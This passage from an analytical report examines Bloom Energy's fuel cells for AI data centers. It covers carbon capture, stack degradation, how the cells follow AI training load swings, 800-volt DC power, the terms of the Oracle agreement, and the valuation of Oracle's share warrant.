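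An ordinary Energy Server vents this carbon dioxide into the atmosphere. To capture it, Bloom has to configure the machine to deliver the anode exhaust separately, and another company has to purify and compress the gas and find somewhere to store it. Those steps use energy, which leaves less electricity to sell.

American Electric Power (AEP) plans to try this on a large scale in Wyoming. Williams (2026) reports in *AEP to Invest $4B in 702 MW Bloom Energy Fuel Cell Plant* that the plant near Cheyenne would supply Google under a 20-year contract and start commercial operation by late 2028. AEP owns 92% of the project company, and funds advised by Basalt Infrastructure Partners own the rest. At 54% efficiency and full power, the plant would produce about 2.3 million metric tons of carbon dioxide a year, so it needs a large, permanent storage site for the gas.

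AEP says it is aiming for near-zero emissions, but according to Williams it has not disclosed the capture technology, the share of carbon dioxide it will capture, or how the gas will be transported and stored. Walter (2026), in *Investing in Wyoming's infrastructure, energy and workforce*, confirmed in November that capture is part of Google's $17 billion investment in the state. The pipeline company Tallgrass is one of the partners, according to Telecompaper's *Google plans first data centre in Wyoming with carbon capture system*. A signed storage agreement and a guaranteed capture rate would be much better evidence than these announcements.

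AEP's 702 MW plant is smaller than the 900 MW of Bloom fuel cells previously reported for Google in Wyoming. The 702 MW may be the expected output of 900 MW of equipment, which would be nearly the same ratio as at Vineland. *AEP in deal to buy up to 1.6 GW* (Howland, 2026) also reports the plant's $4 billion budget, which comes to about $5,700 per kilowatt. Fuel cells alone cost $3,000 to $4,000 per kilowatt, but AEP's total includes engineering, construction and other infrastructure.

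On Bloom's October earnings call, KR Sridhar described carbon capture as a market worth more than $1 trillion to the company, 董 reported. The chemistry supports his claim that capture is easier with fuel cells than with turbines, but it does not show whether customers will pay for it. Bloom did not mention carbon capture when it announced the Oracle agreement.

### Aging and stack replacement

Solid oxide cells wear out even though they have no moving parts. At 800 °C the fine nickel particles in the anode slowly clump together, metal parts oxidize, and impurities build up on the electrodes. These changes raise the cell's electrical resistance, so more of the fuel's energy becomes heat instead of electricity.

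A simplified formula connects the voltage of a cell to its efficiency:

stack efficiency ≈ (cell voltage ÷ 1.04) × share of fuel used

If all the energy in methane (lower heating value) became electricity, each cell would produce 1.04 volts. Suppose a new cell runs at 0.85 volts and uses 85% of its fuel. Its efficiency is then 69%, or about 65% after subtracting the power lost in the inverters and used by the blowers. If the voltage falls to 0.70 volts, the final efficiency drops to roughly 53%. These voltages are illustrative, but the resulting efficiencies match the two ends of Bloom's range.

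The data sheet does not explain the gap between 65% and 53% efficiency, but it is probably the difference between new and worn stacks. If so, a worn stack needs 23% more gas than a new one to make the same electricity. A large plant will usually contain stacks of different ages, so its average should fall in between. At 59%, for example, it would use about 6.4 million Btu of gas and emit about 750 lb of carbon dioxide per MWh. The owner still has to plan the gas supply for years when efficiency is low, particularly if all the stacks were new at the same time and so age together.

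Bloom Energy says it has increased cell life more than two and a half times since its first generation, but doesn't say how many years its cells last. SemiAnalysis estimates that stacks now last five or six years, which would mean the early ones lasted a little over two.

If a stack's efficiency falls from 65% to 53% over five or six years, it loses about 0.35 to 0.42% of its original performance every 1,000 hours. In an independent test, Forschungszentrum Jülich, a German research center, ran a small solid oxide stack for more than 100,000 hours between 2007 and 2019. It lost roughly 0.5% of its voltage per 1,000 hours, so Bloom's implied rate is believable, perhaps slightly optimistic. The comparison is rough because the Jülich stack ran under steady laboratory conditions, while Bloom's machines run on real-world gas supplies under changing loads.

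Under its standard service agreements, Bloom monitors the machines remotely and replaces worn cells for an ongoing fee. Because the design is modular, Bloom can replace them gradually without shutting down the plant. An outsider can best judge stack wear by tracking how much gas a plant uses per megawatt-hour over several years. Availability figures don't measure this wear, because a worn stack can stay available while using considerably more gas.

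### Following an AI load

The thousands of chips training a large AI model all calculate at the same time, pause to exchange results, then calculate again. According to *EasyRider* (2026), a paper proposing a new power supply for server racks, an Nvidia H100 chip's power draw falls by about 80% within milliseconds when it pauses.

The swings add up because the chips pause together. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) considers an H100 chip that uses 700 watts when working and about 100 watts when idle. After allowing for losses in the power supply, each chip causes a swing of 667 watts, and 100,000 chips cause a swing of 67 MW. The swings repeat at intervals of one second to tens of seconds. Their size roughly matches the data center swings of 50 to 100 MW that Bloom Energy reports from its own tests. Inference, or answering users' questions, produces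 a smoother load, according to *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers*, a review of energy storage by Mohammadi, Wang and colleagues (2026).

A large grid can spread such a swing over many power plants. At a site with no grid connection, the on-site plant has to handle all of it, and a hot fuel cell cannot do so alone. The reaction in the cell is fast, but the fuel supply adjusts more slowly. If the computers draw more current than the incoming hydrogen can support, the anode runs short of fuel and its nickel can oxidize, which damages the cell. The control system therefore has to increase the gas flow before it lets the stack deliver more current. Sudden temperature changes can also damage the cell by cracking its ceramic.

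Estimates of fuel cells' response time vary. Mohammadi and colleagues give a range of seconds to minutes in their overview of storage and backup equipment. Data Center Frontier's *AI and Data Center Energy Demands*, which is sponsored content, gives seconds for the fuel cells alone and milliseconds when they work with supercapacitors, which store a small amount of energy and release it very quickly.

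In 2024, Bloom Energy claimed that its load-following Energy Server could follow a jump from 40 to 100% of load almost instantaneously. In its annual report, Bloom claims that its machines respond at least twice as fast as turbines and engines, but it attributes the instantaneous response to supercapacitors. A buyer who relies on that instantaneous response therefore needs enough supercapacitors for the whole site.

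To estimate how much energy they have to store, we can take the 67 MW swing and assume that the computers spend half of each cycle at high power and half at low power while the fuel cells supply the average.

| Event | Most power from storage | Energy from storage |
|---|---|---|
| Swing repeating every second | 33 MW | about 5 kWh |
| Swing repeating every 30 seconds | 33 MW | about 140 kWh |
| Load jumps by 67 MW and the fuel cells take 30 seconds to catch up | 67 MW | about 280 kWh |

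Even 280 kWh is only about what four electric car batteries hold. The difficulty is delivering it repeatedly at tens of megawatts. The storage must also absorb surplus power when the load falls, because the fuel cells take time to reduce their output.

Supercapacitors are a sensible choice because repeated use wears out ordinary batteries. Bloom rates its own at more than a million cycles, a count they would reach in about 12 days at one swing per second. Small swings use only part of a supercapacitor's capacity, though, and should wear it much less than full cycles do. Mohammadi and colleagues also find that supercapacitors tolerate very frequent cycling with little damage. A buyer should still ask how much of the capacity each rated cycle uses before relying on the rating to estimate how long the supercapacitors will last.

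Engineers can also remove the swings in power demand before they reach the power plant. The *EasyRider* design smooths them at the rack. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes software that gives the chips dummy calculations during the pauses. The software completely removed the training pulses on a region-scale cluster, but the dummy calculations waste electricity. If Oracle and OpenAI adopt such methods, their fuel cells will have much smaller swings to follow.

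Like fuel cells, turbines and engines need help handling swings in AI loads. Ghosh, Mohammed and Sadi (2026), in *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers*, simulated a data center with on-site gas generators and found that it could run reliably with large batteries. A generator's heavy spinning parts cushion the first moment of a swing, but repeated swings can make those parts vibrate, which doesn't happen in fuel cells because they have no shaft.

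Fuel cells with supercapacitors should therefore be able to power AI training, and may well need fewer batteries than turbines do. But Bloom's largest site before Vineland had a capacity of 80 MW, not much more than the 67 MW swing in one large cluster's power demand. Voltage and frequency measurements taken during model training at a large site with no grid connection would be good evidence of whether this works.

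### What 800-volt direct current saves

Fuel cells produce direct current and chips use it, but most data centers convert the electricity to alternating current in between. Inverters convert the fuel cells' output, transformers change its voltage, and backup power equipment often converts it to direct current and back. Power supplies in the racks then convert it to direct current at about 50 volts, and the servers reduce that to about one volt for the chips. Each of these steps loses some energy as heat.

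New data center designs distribute direct current at 800 volts instead, which removes some of these steps. The higher voltage also reduces the current, so a rack needs far less copper. A one-megawatt rack draws 20,000 amperes at 50 volts but only 1,250 at 800 volts.

In a 2026 presentation, Bloom Energy claimed a 7 to 10% gain in efficiency and a 35% reduction in capital cost. Independent work supports the claim that there are gains but has not yet confirmed their size. *Sequential Operating Simulation of Solid State Transformer-Driven Next-Generation 800 VDC Data Center* (2026) found losses of about 2% in a simulated 800-volt system, less than in a conventional one. The 800-volt system drew alternating current through electronic transformers, so the result is weak evidence for the extra saving from fuel cells.

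*How AI Load Swings Reduce Datacenter Power Conversion Efficiency* (Joshi, Alenezi et al., 2026) calculates the losses inside a rack from measured efficiency curves. Converting 240-volt alternating current to 51-volt direct current loses about 3.2% of the power under a steady load and 4% when the load swings once a second. Including the final step down to the chip, the losses are 9% and 10.5%. Fewer conversions would therefore help AI training in particular, because its load swings.

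But an 800-volt system still has to step the voltage down for the chip, so it cannot save all of that 9 to 10.5%. Most of a 7 to 10% gain would have to come from equipment outside the rack. Bloom's figure is plausible for a data center with old-fashioned backup equipment and several transformers, but probably too high for an efficient new one.

Sridhar told investors that 800-volt power would save more than $5 billion per gigawatt over the first five years, according to 董. Lower electricity use cannot account for most of that. If the design saves 7 to 10% of a gigawatt, or 70 to 100 MW, the electricity is worth about $60 million to $90 million a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, or less than $500 million over five years. The rest would have to come from cheaper equipment or from using the saved power to run more chips. SemiAnalysis estimates revenue of $10 million to $12 million per megawatt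 per year, so another 70 to 100 MW of computing would bring in $3.5 billion to $6 billion over five years. That is close to Sridhar's figure, but it is revenue before subtracting the cost of the additional chips.

Oracle may not get these savings soon. When Bloom Energy announced the agreement in April, it described its technology only as "aligned to emerging standards such as 800 V dc" and did not say that any Oracle site would use direct current. The February 2026 data sheet for the Energy Server lists only alternating-current output, at 400, 415 or 480 volts. In a Bloom survey, 45% of respondents expected to adopt direct-current designs by 2028, which is after most of Oracle's first 1.2 GW is due to be in place.

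## What the agreement commits each company to

Oracle and Bloom have not published their master services agreement, but Bloom has told investors how its contracts usually work, and its accounts include a few details about Oracle. Together with the announcements, these give a fair idea of what Oracle must buy and what it only plans to buy.

### From general terms to a working plant

The general terms in a master services agreement typically cover liability, payment deadlines, warranties and disputes, but not quantities. When the customer wants equipment for a particular site, the two companies sign a shorter document, often called a statement of work, with the number of units, the price and the dates. The general terms apply to it automatically, so the companies don't have to renegotiate them for each data center.

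Oracle only has to buy what it has ordered, unless the master agreement includes a minimum purchase, and Bloom has not announced one. The revenue note in Bloom's 2025 accounts, reproduced by edgar.tools, refers to "executed statements of work" with a "key hyperscaler" (one of the largest cloud companies), which the context makes clear is Oracle. The two companies were therefore already using separate orders before they announced the larger agreement. By the end of 2025, Bloom had fulfilled about 28% of its equipment and installation obligations under those orders, judging by how much of the Oracle warrant's value it had deducted from revenue.

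Once a customer orders, Bloom has to deliver and install the fuel cells and have them running on time. Simon Edwards, Bloom's chief financial officer, told investors on the second-quarter earnings call that every contract includes a committed date for commercial operation (StatementDog transcript, *Bloom Energy Corporation (BE) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, 2026). Bloom records revenue when the customer gains control of the equipment, but it often cannot bill the customer until the project reaches an agreed milestone.

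Bloom then maintains the plant for a fee. AllMind AI's *Bloom Energy (BE) Q1 2026 Earnings Transcript* (2026), a machine-written summary, reports that every system Bloom sells comes with a 10- to 15-year service contract. If stacks last five or six years, Bloom would have to replace them once or twice during the contract. Service is therefore a substantial commitment that continues long after Bloom records the sale.

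### What Bloom usually guarantees

Bloom normally guarantees the output and efficiency of its fuel cells for the length of the contract. If a plant produces too little electricity or uses too much gas, Bloom pays the customer for the difference at a rate set in the contract, according to the commitments note in the same accounts (also on edgar.tools).

Suppose Bloom guarantees that a plant producing 100 MW all year will use 6.4 million Btu of gas per MWh, and the plant uses 6.9 million instead. Over 876,000 MWh, the extra gas comes to 438,000 million Btu. At a contract rate of $4 per million Btu, Bloom would owe about $1.8 million for the year. (These figures are only illustrative.)

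Bloom paid customers $18.0 million under such guarantees in 2025, less than 1% of its revenue that year and down from $25.9 million in 2023. The decline is mildly encouraging because the number of installed fuel cells grew over the same period, but a supplier can also keep these payments low by guaranteeing less. If Oracle's 1.2 GW order had the same ratio of guaranteed output to installed capacity as Vineland, only about 0.9 GW would be guaranteed.

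The guaranteed level matters because outsiders disagree about how well the machines perform. Hunterbrook's *Do Bloom's Fuel Cells Work as Claimed?* concludes from state filings, South Korean generation data and interviews that they do not. Hunterbrook has an affiliated investment fund that can trade on its reporting, so its conclusions deserve some caution, but its point about scale is hard to dismiss. It calculates that Project Jupiter alone would be ten times the size of all the Bloom fuel cells in the US with metered output, which implies that public evidence covers only about 245 MW.

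Bloom also gives some customers a financial guarantee. In December 2024 it provided a major customer with a $100 million letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay if the supplier fails to perform, for a 100 MW order. On the same terms, 1.2 GW would require a $1.2 billion letter of credit. At the end of 2025, Bloom's outstanding letters of credit to customers and other counterparties totaled $26.6 million, so any letter of credit Oracle had then was for no more than that.

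### What is ordered, intended and undisclosed

| | What the companies have published | What they have not |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered | 1.2 GW | The sites, and how much Bloom has delivered to each |
| Intended | Up to another 1.6 GW | Any minimum, and any deadline for ordering |
| Price | Nothing | The price of equipment, installation and service |
| Delivery | Deployment of the 1.2 GW in 2026 and 2027 | Dates for each site, and penalties for delay |
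| Cancellation | Nothing | Fees, deposits and any right to postpone |
| Performance | Bloom's usual practice | The output and efficiency guaranteed to Oracle |

On the day of the announcement, Bloom filed a Form 8-K, the report US companies use to disclose major events. Bloom Energy's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) includes the full text of Oracle's warrant but not the master services agreement. US securities rules generally let companies keep ordinary commercial contracts private unless the business depends heavily on one of them, so the omission doesn't mean the agreement is weak.

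The cancellation terms are probably the most important gap, because Project Jupiter could be late. Oracle sent its September force majeure notice to the campus developer, not to Bloom, so the notice does not show that Oracle has tried to cancel or postpone any fuel cells. In a television interview a week later, Bloom's chief executive, KR Sridhar, played down the danger, saying that Bloom could redirect units to another site even when they were already on trucks (Scott, *Bloom Energy (NYSE: BE) CEO Dismisses Oracle Force Majeure Fears*, 2026).

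Sridhar is right that standard 325 kW units are easier to move than a large turbine built for one plant. But his argument is about Bloom's revenue, not what Oracle would owe if it did not take the units. It also holds only while other customers want the units. Another customer for 50 MW is easy to find in a shortage, but 2.45 GW is considerably more than Bloom had installed in total by mid-2025.

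According to StatementDog's summary of the second-quarter call, the financiers who buy Bloom's equipment must take delivery even if a project is late, and Bloom had allowed for delays in its 2026 forecast. Bloom can also generally cancel component orders up to 90 days before delivery. If Oracle never ordered the remaining 1.6 GW, Bloom would lose expected sales, but it should not be left with many unwanted parts unless it had bought them far in advance.

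### How much depends on Project Jupiter

Two weeks after the agreement, Oracle (2026) announced that Project Jupiter would have up to 2.45 GW of installed Bloom capacity "as part of" the expanded partnership. The full 2.45 GW would be 87.5% of the 2.8 GW, leaving 0.35 GW for Oracle's other sites.

No public source settles whether the 1.2 GW already ordered includes fuel cells for Project Jupiter. Arithmetic suggests that it does. Oracle has 1.6 GW left to order under the agreement, which is not enough for a 2.45 GW campus. The other 0.85 GW would have to come from the existing order:

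| Fuel cells at Project Jupiter | Least amount that must come from the 1.2 GW already ordered |
|---|---|
| 2.45 GW | 0.85 GW |
| 2.0 GW | 0.4 GW |
| 1.6 GW or less | None |

The dates, however, suggest that the 1.2 GW is meant for sites other than Project Jupiter. Bloomberg Law reported that Oracle would use that capacity in 2026 and 2027, but Project Jupiter is due to open in 2028 and its microgrid was still unbuilt in mid-October 2026. Bloom could still deliver 0.85 GW there during 2027 if the state issues the air permit soon, but the schedule would be tight.

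Several explanations could reconcile the arithmetic with the dates. Both 2.8 GW and 2.45 GW are upper limits, so the campus may end up with fewer fuel cells. Oracle and Bloom could also enlarge the agreement, or Oracle could move equipment between sites. Part of the 1.2 GW is probably for Project Jupiter, but how much is very uncertain.

Bloom's risk depends on how much of Oracle's firm order is for Project Jupiter in New Mexico. If 0.85 GW is, 71% of the firm order relies on a campus that has no air permit or gas pipeline. If none is, the firm order is safer, but Oracle has not yet ordered any fuel cells for its largest planned site, and a long delay there would mainly threaten the 1.6 GW that Oracle intends to buy but has not committed to.

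The existing sites don't help much in working out the split. According to 董, Sridhar told investors in October that Oracle's first Bloom project was in Utah. That accounts for one of the other sites, but Bloom has not given the Utah project's capacity.

### Who buys the fuel cells

The company that uses the electricity is often not the one that buys the equipment. Edwards explained on the second-quarter call that every Bloom deal starts with a contract with the end customer, which can either buy the fuel cells outright or pay for them over time. Customers who pay over time have three main options:

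- a power purchase agreement, with a price per kilowatt-hour
- a capacity agreement, in which they pay for the ability to draw a certain amount of power
- an equipment lease, with a price based on installed capacity

Most customers choose to pay over time, so Bloom brings in a financier, which buys and owns the fuel cells and supplies the end customer under the contract Bloom arranged. Bloom receives its money early, the end customer avoids a large upfront cost, and the financier earns a return from years of payments.

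At Vineland, for example, Nebius signed the contract to use the power, and a company called Industrial Development Funding is buying the fuel cells for cash. Industrial Development Funding and its partners, including Oaktree and Morgan Stanley, have committed a total of $2.6 billion to Bloom projects.

Bloom's accounts suggest that Oracle has a similar arrangement. Bloom records the Oracle warrant as a payment to its "customer's customer," so the buyer must be another company, at least for some of the 2025 orders. But on the second-quarter call, Sridhar described Oracle as Bloom's first direct hyperscaler customer. Both descriptions can be true because, according to Edwards, "customer" in Bloom's filings can mean either the financier or the company using the power. Oracle probably negotiated with Bloom directly and had another company make the purchase.

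The most obvious candidate is Brookfield, a large Canadian infrastructure investor. In the fall of 2025 it agreed to finance up to $5 billion of Bloom projects for AI data centers, and in June 2026 it raised that to $25 billion. At the typical fuel cell prices given earlier, $25 billion would buy roughly 6 to 8 GW, far more than the 2.8 GW in Oracle's agreement. Like Oracle's agreement, however, Brookfield's is a framework for future projects, and Brookfield does not have to spend the money all at once.

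Bloom sold $373.3 million of equipment and services to joint ventures with Brookfield in the first quarter of 2026, up from $2.8 million a year earlier, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bloom Energy Fueling Transition to Critical AI Infrastructure Provider* (2026). These sales made up half of Bloom's revenue for the quarter. If all of the money was for fuel cells at typical prices, it would have paid for around 100 MW.

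The timing fits Oracle's order, which Bloom said it was already deploying in April. But neither company has named Brookfield as the buyer, and the joint ventures may have bought fuel cells for other data centers. At Project Jupiter, the owner could also be the power plant's developer, Yucca Growth Infrastructure, or a separate company set up to hold the equipment.

Bloom classes the Brookfield ventures as related parties, meaning it has a stake in them or some influence over them. Sales to a related party are weaker evidence of demand than sales to an independent buyer, because the seller may share the risk that the equipment will sit idle. Edwards's account is somewhat reassuring, since Bloom says it signs the end customer first. The best evidence would be a financing document for an Oracle site that identifies the owner and how long Oracle must pay.

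### What counts as backlog

Bloom's backlog should include the undelivered part of Oracle's 1.2 GW but not the 1.6 GW that Oracle intends to buy, because backlog covers only signed contracts. Bloom's executives have mentioned "slot reservations," according to an AI-generated summary in AllInvestView's *Bloom Energy Corporation*. These presumably hold a place in the production schedule before the customer signs a full order, so it is worth asking whether Bloom includes any in its backlog.

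Edwards described the backlog by end customer: large cloud companies, smaller AI clouds, data center operators, and commercial and industrial users. Revenue figures show the equipment's buyer. An Oracle project can appear under Oracle in a discussion of backlog and under a financier in the sales figures a few months later.

Accounts of Oracle's share of the backlog differ. AllMind AI's summary of the first-quarter call reports that more than half of the data center backlog came from customers other than Oracle, while MarketBeat reports that more than half came from hyperscalers. Both statements could be true, but they are probably two versions of the same remark. AllMind AI also misstates Bloom's revenue growth that quarter as 13.4% rather than 130%, so its version is not very reliable.

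The size of Bloom's backlog depends heavily on how it is defined. LongYield, an investment newsletter, put it at $20 billion in April 2026. In its audited accounts for 2025, Bloom reported $394.4 million of unfulfilled obligations, mainly for equipment and installation, plus $25.0 million for service.

This gap is less alarming than it looks because the audited figure leaves out contracts that Bloom expected from the start to complete within a year. Sridhar says Bloom can book, ship and record the revenue from an order within the same year. The $20 billion probably also includes many years of service fees. Still, the $20 billion is a poor measure of firm equipment orders, and the audited figure is a poor measure of total demand.

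### How to tell when Oracle orders more

The clearest sign that Oracle has committed to buying more would be a new announcement that raises the contracted capacity above 1.2 GW. A higher upper limit, or another statement of what Oracle "intends" to buy, would be much weaker evidence.

Bloom's annual report for 2026, due in early 2027, should also help clarify these commitments. The 1.2 GW is worth several billion dollars at typical prices. If Oracle's orders run for more than a year and Bloom still has most of the equipment to deliver, the unfulfilled obligations it reports should rise from hundreds of millions of dollars to billions. If they don't, Bloom has either delivered most of the order or written the contracts so that each lasts less than a year. Its revenue and its sales to Brookfield would help show which.

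Bloom's customer deposits, which show that buyers have put money behind their orders, fell from $220.1 million at the end of 2024 to $78.2 million at the end of 2025. A large increase would suggest new firm orders, but a low balance is weak evidence that there are none when financiers pay in cash on delivery.

Oracle's filings provide a partial check. If Oracle buys fuel cells itself, they should eventually appear among its assets. If it leases them, the payments belong with its lease commitments, and a power contract with a minimum payment belongs with its purchase commitments. But Oracle has so many data center commitments that it may not list the fuel cells separately. A jump in Bloom's unfulfilled obligations together with a new Oracle commitment of similar size and length would be much stronger evidence than either alone.

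## The share warrant and Bloom's stock price

Alongside the fuel cell orders, Bloom gave Oracle a warrant to buy its shares at a fixed price. Oracle exercised the warrant on 1 May 2026, about three weeks after receiving it, and got shares worth roughly $626 million. Almost all of that value came from the rise in Bloom's share price after the companies agreed on the terms.

### The terms

The warrant covered up to 3,531,073 Class A shares, Bloom's ordinary shares, at $113.28 each. That was the closing price on 28 October 2025, the day the companies agreed on the warrant, according to Bloom Energy. To buy all the shares, Oracle would have paid:

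3,531,073 × $113.28 = $399,999,949

This is $51 short of $400 million, so the companies almost certainly chose $400 million first and divided it by the share price to get the number of shares.

Bloom also published its third-quarter results on 28 October. Revenue was $519 million, above the average analyst forecast of $412.4 million, as the Associated Press (2025) reported in *Bloom Energy: Q3 Earnings Snapshot*. If Bloom released the results after the market closed, as companies often do, the $113.28 price did not yet reflect them.

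Bloom promised Oracle the warrant in October, but the companies still had to negotiate the document. Bloom issued it on 9 April 2026 at the October price and gave Oracle until 9 October 2026 to use it. According to Bloom Energy, Oracle could exercise it immediately, in whole or in part, and pay in cash or with part of the warrant's own value. The published terms did not require Oracle to order more fuel cells first. Oracle could not transfer the warrant without Bloom's consent, and the warrant gave Oracle no voting rights or dividends until Oracle exercised it.

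Bloom had about 280 million shares outstanding at the end of 2025 (Bloom Energy, 2026). Exercising the warrant in full would have increased that number by 1.26%, so a 1% stake in the company would have become 0.99%.

### What the warrant was worth

The simplest measure is the gain from exercising the warrant and selling the shares at once:

gain = (market price − $113.28) × 3,531,073

After Bloom announced the 2.8 GW agreement in April, its shares traded at about $219. At that price, the gain on the warrant was ($219 − $113.28) × 3,531,073, or about $373 million.

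A warrant with months left to run is worth more than this. The shares may rise further, and if they fall below the fixed price the holder can simply let the warrant lapse. Option-pricing models estimate the value of that choice. Bloom used the best-known one, the Black-Scholes formula:

value per share = S × N(d₁) − K × e^(−rT) × N(d₂)

d₁ = [ln(S ÷ K) + (r + σ² ÷ 2) × T] ÷ (σ√T), and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

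S is the market price, K the fixed price, r the interest rate, T the time left in years, and σ the volatility, which measures how much the share price varies over a year. N is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns d₁ and d₂ into numbers between 0 and 1.

To value the warrant at the end of 2025, Bloom assumed an interest rate of 3.6%, a term of half a year and a volatility of 96.2%, according to *Revenue Recognition*, a note in its annual accounts. The shares then stood at about $87, judging by the year-to-date gain reported in *Bloom Energy Revenue Jumped 138%* (Jadeja, 2026). With these inputs, N(d₁) is 0.49 and N(d₂) is 0.24. The formula gives about $15.90 per share, or $56 million for the whole warrant, compared with Bloom's own estimate of $55.9 million. Oracle would have lost money by exercising the warrant that day, because it would have paid $113.28 for shares worth about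 $87.

Bloom valued the warrant at $251.6 million when issuing it in April, as Willis (2026) reported in *Oracle got Bloom warrant valued at $251.6 million*. Under the December assumptions, that value implies a share price of about $167. Oracle would have gained about $190 million by exercising the warrant immediately, and the remaining $60 million or so was the value of having six months to decide.

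| Date | Share price | Gain from exercising that day | Bloom's model value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | about $87 | None (not yet issued) | $55.9 million |
| 9 April 2026 | about $167 (estimate) | about $190 million | $251.6 million |
| After the 13 April announcement | about $219 | $373 million | Not published |
| 1 May 2026 | about $291 (estimate) | about $626 million | None, because Oracle exercised |

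### What Oracle received

Oracle did not pay the $400 million. It chose a cashless exercise, in which the company issuing the shares keeps back enough of them to cover the purchase price and hands over the rest:

shares received = 3,531,073 × (price − $113.28) ÷ price

Willis reports that Bloom issued Oracle 1,905,433 shares this way, plus another 248,798 as an incentive to accept the method. Bloom valued the additional shares at $72.3 million, or about $291 each. At that price, all 2,154,231 shares were worth about $626 million.

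The incentive appears to have been a correction for a low share price in the formula rather than a gift. The first 1,905,433 shares correspond to a price of about $246, well below the $291 at which Bloom valued the 248,798 additional shares. The formula probably used an average of recent prices, as contracts often do, and such an average lags when a share is rising quickly. At the lower price, Oracle would have done about $72 million better by paying cash. The additional shares brought its total to almost exactly what the formula gives at $291.

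Bloom issued about 1.4 million fewer shares than it would have if Oracle had paid cash, but gave up $400 million. It could afford to, as Sridhar said a month later that Bloom did not need to sell shares to meet demand, according to Bloomberg's *Bloom CEO Has No Plans to Sell Shares After AI Investor Run-up* (2026). Oracle's shares added 0.77% to the number outstanding at the end of 2025. Oracle's gain cost the other shareholders about $2.20 per share.

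Neither company has published how much Oracle made in the end, so that amount is less certain. Oracle (2026) listed the sale of its "Bloom Energy warrants" among the one-time events of its fiscal year, which ended on 31 May. Oracle had already exercised the warrant, so it probably sold the shares within the month.

Oracle's earnings give a rough check. One-time investment gains raised its adjusted earnings for the quarter from $2.03 to $2.11 a share. Allowing for rounding, those eight cents across about 2.9 billion shares come to between $200 million and $265 million after tax. Bloom is the most likely source, because Oracle's other large gain that year, from selling the chip designer Ampere, came in an earlier quarter.

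This is much less than $626 million, but Oracle may not have counted all of it as an investment gain. Companies normally treat shares from a supplier as a discount on their purchases. If Oracle did this with the initial $251.6 million, the investment gain was the later rise of about $374 million, or roughly $295 million after federal tax at 21%. That is still slightly above the range, so Oracle may have sold some shares below $291 or had losses on other investments. Oracle very probably gained several hundred million dollars from the warrant, partly as a discount and partly as an investment profit.

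### Why Bloom offered it

A supplier that gives its customer shares is offering a discount that requires no cash and is worth most when the supplier is doing well. For a company in Bloom's position, winning a very large customer also brings credibility that cutting prices for smaller customers would not. Bloom Energy gave a similar reason in October 2025, writing that the warrant would help speed adoption of its fuel cells at large AI data centers.

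The disadvantage is that the supplier does not know how large a discount it is giving. The warrant was valued at $251.6 million at issue, or 5 to 7% of the $3.6 billion to $4.8 billion estimated earlier for Oracle's 1.2 GW, which is a fairly ordinary discount for a large order. Three weeks later, Oracle's Bloom shares were worth $626 million, or 13 to 17% of the same estimate.

Oracle apparently sold within weeks, which weakens another common argument for such warrants here, that they give the customer a stake in the supplier's success. Bloom had more influence before it issued the warrant than after. It issued the warrant only four days before announcing the larger agreement, which suggests that the companies negotiated the two together, although neither has confirmed this.

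It is also unclear how much of the warrant was for Project Jupiter. Willis asked both companies, but Bloom declined to go beyond its public documents and Oracle did not reply. When Bloom promised the warrant in October 2025, the campus plan still used gas turbines, so Bloom probably did not offer it specifically for that site.

### How Bloom accounts for it

Under US accounting rules, a company that gives shares to a customer normally has to treat them as a price reduction. If Bloom sells equipment for $100 million and gives the customer $5 million of shares, it records $95 million in revenue. Without this rule, a company could make its sales look larger by charging a high price and returning part of it in shares. The rule also covers shares given to a customer's customer, such as Oracle when a financier buys the fuel cells.

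Bloom deducts the warrant's value from revenue gradually, as it delivers and installs the equipment. In 2025 it deducted $15.9 million, nearly all from product revenue. Until it issued the warrant, Bloom had to update the estimated value at the end of each period. Accounting rules then fixed it at $251.6 million, and the $72.3 million of additional shares brought the total to $323.9 million. Bloom will therefore deduct only about half of the $626 million from revenue. The rest is just as real a cost to shareholders, but it appears only as dilution.

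By 30 June 2026, Bloom Energy had deducted only about $17 million, or 5%, of the discount. The remaining $306.5 million was on its balance sheet as a "customer consideration asset", meaning a discount it had given but not yet deducted. Bloom classed $91.0 million of this as a current asset, which it would normally expect to deduct within a year, and the other $215.5 million as long-term.

These figures offer a rare clue to the delivery schedule, provided that Bloom spreads the discount evenly over the equipment:

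| | Share of the discount | If spread over 1.2 GW | If spread over 2.8 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deducted by June 2026 | 5% | about 65 MW | about 150 MW |
| Due by June 2027 | 28% | about 340 MW | about 790 MW |
| Later | 67% | about 800 MW | about 1,860 MW |

Bloom plans to deploy the 1.2 GW during 2026 and 2027. If it spreads the discount over 1.2 GW, two-thirds of that equipment would arrive after June 2027, leaving at most six months to deploy it on schedule. The 2.8 GW column fits the published schedule better, but Bloom has not disclosed which base it uses. In the first quarter of 2026, Bloom reversed $3.1 million of earlier deductions, even though the warrant was probably gaining value. New Oracle orders would explain the reversal, because they would make the equipment already delivered a smaller share of the total.

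The same balance sheet lists the discount as a related-party item. Bloom's ventures with Brookfield are related parties, so this makes it more likely that the ventures bought at least some of Oracle's fuel cells.

### Bloom's share price since 2025

Bloom's shares traded as low as $22.81 in July 2025, the month of its first order from Oracle. The Associated Press reported that by 28 October they had risen fivefold since the start of the year. They then fell about 23% by the end of December and rose by much more the following spring.

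The table combines closing prices from Equibles' *BE · Bloom Energy Corp · Documents* and Google Finance's *Bloom Energy Corp* with Jadeja's figures and the estimates above.

| Date | Price | Change and context |
|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | $113.28 | Bloom and Oracle fix the warrant price |
| 31 December 2025 | about $87 | Down 23% since 28 October |
| 9 April 2026 | about $167 (estimate) | Bloom issues the warrant |
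| After 13 April | about $219 | Up about 31% since 9 April |
| 1 May | about $291 (estimate) | Up a further 33%, after the first-quarter results |
| By 2 July | $351.28 | Record high, probably in May or June |
| 31 July | $205.81 | Down 41% from the record |
| 25 September | $288.70 | Up 8.3% on the day and 40% since 31 July |
| 23 October | $193.30 | Down 11.2% on the day after the third-quarter results |
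| 23 November | $170.59 | Up as much as 19% during the day |

The rise in late April had at least two possible causes besides the Oracle agreement. Project Jupiter switched to Bloom fuel cells on 27 April, and Bloom filed its first-quarter report two days later. At the stock's record high, the company was worth about $100 billion.

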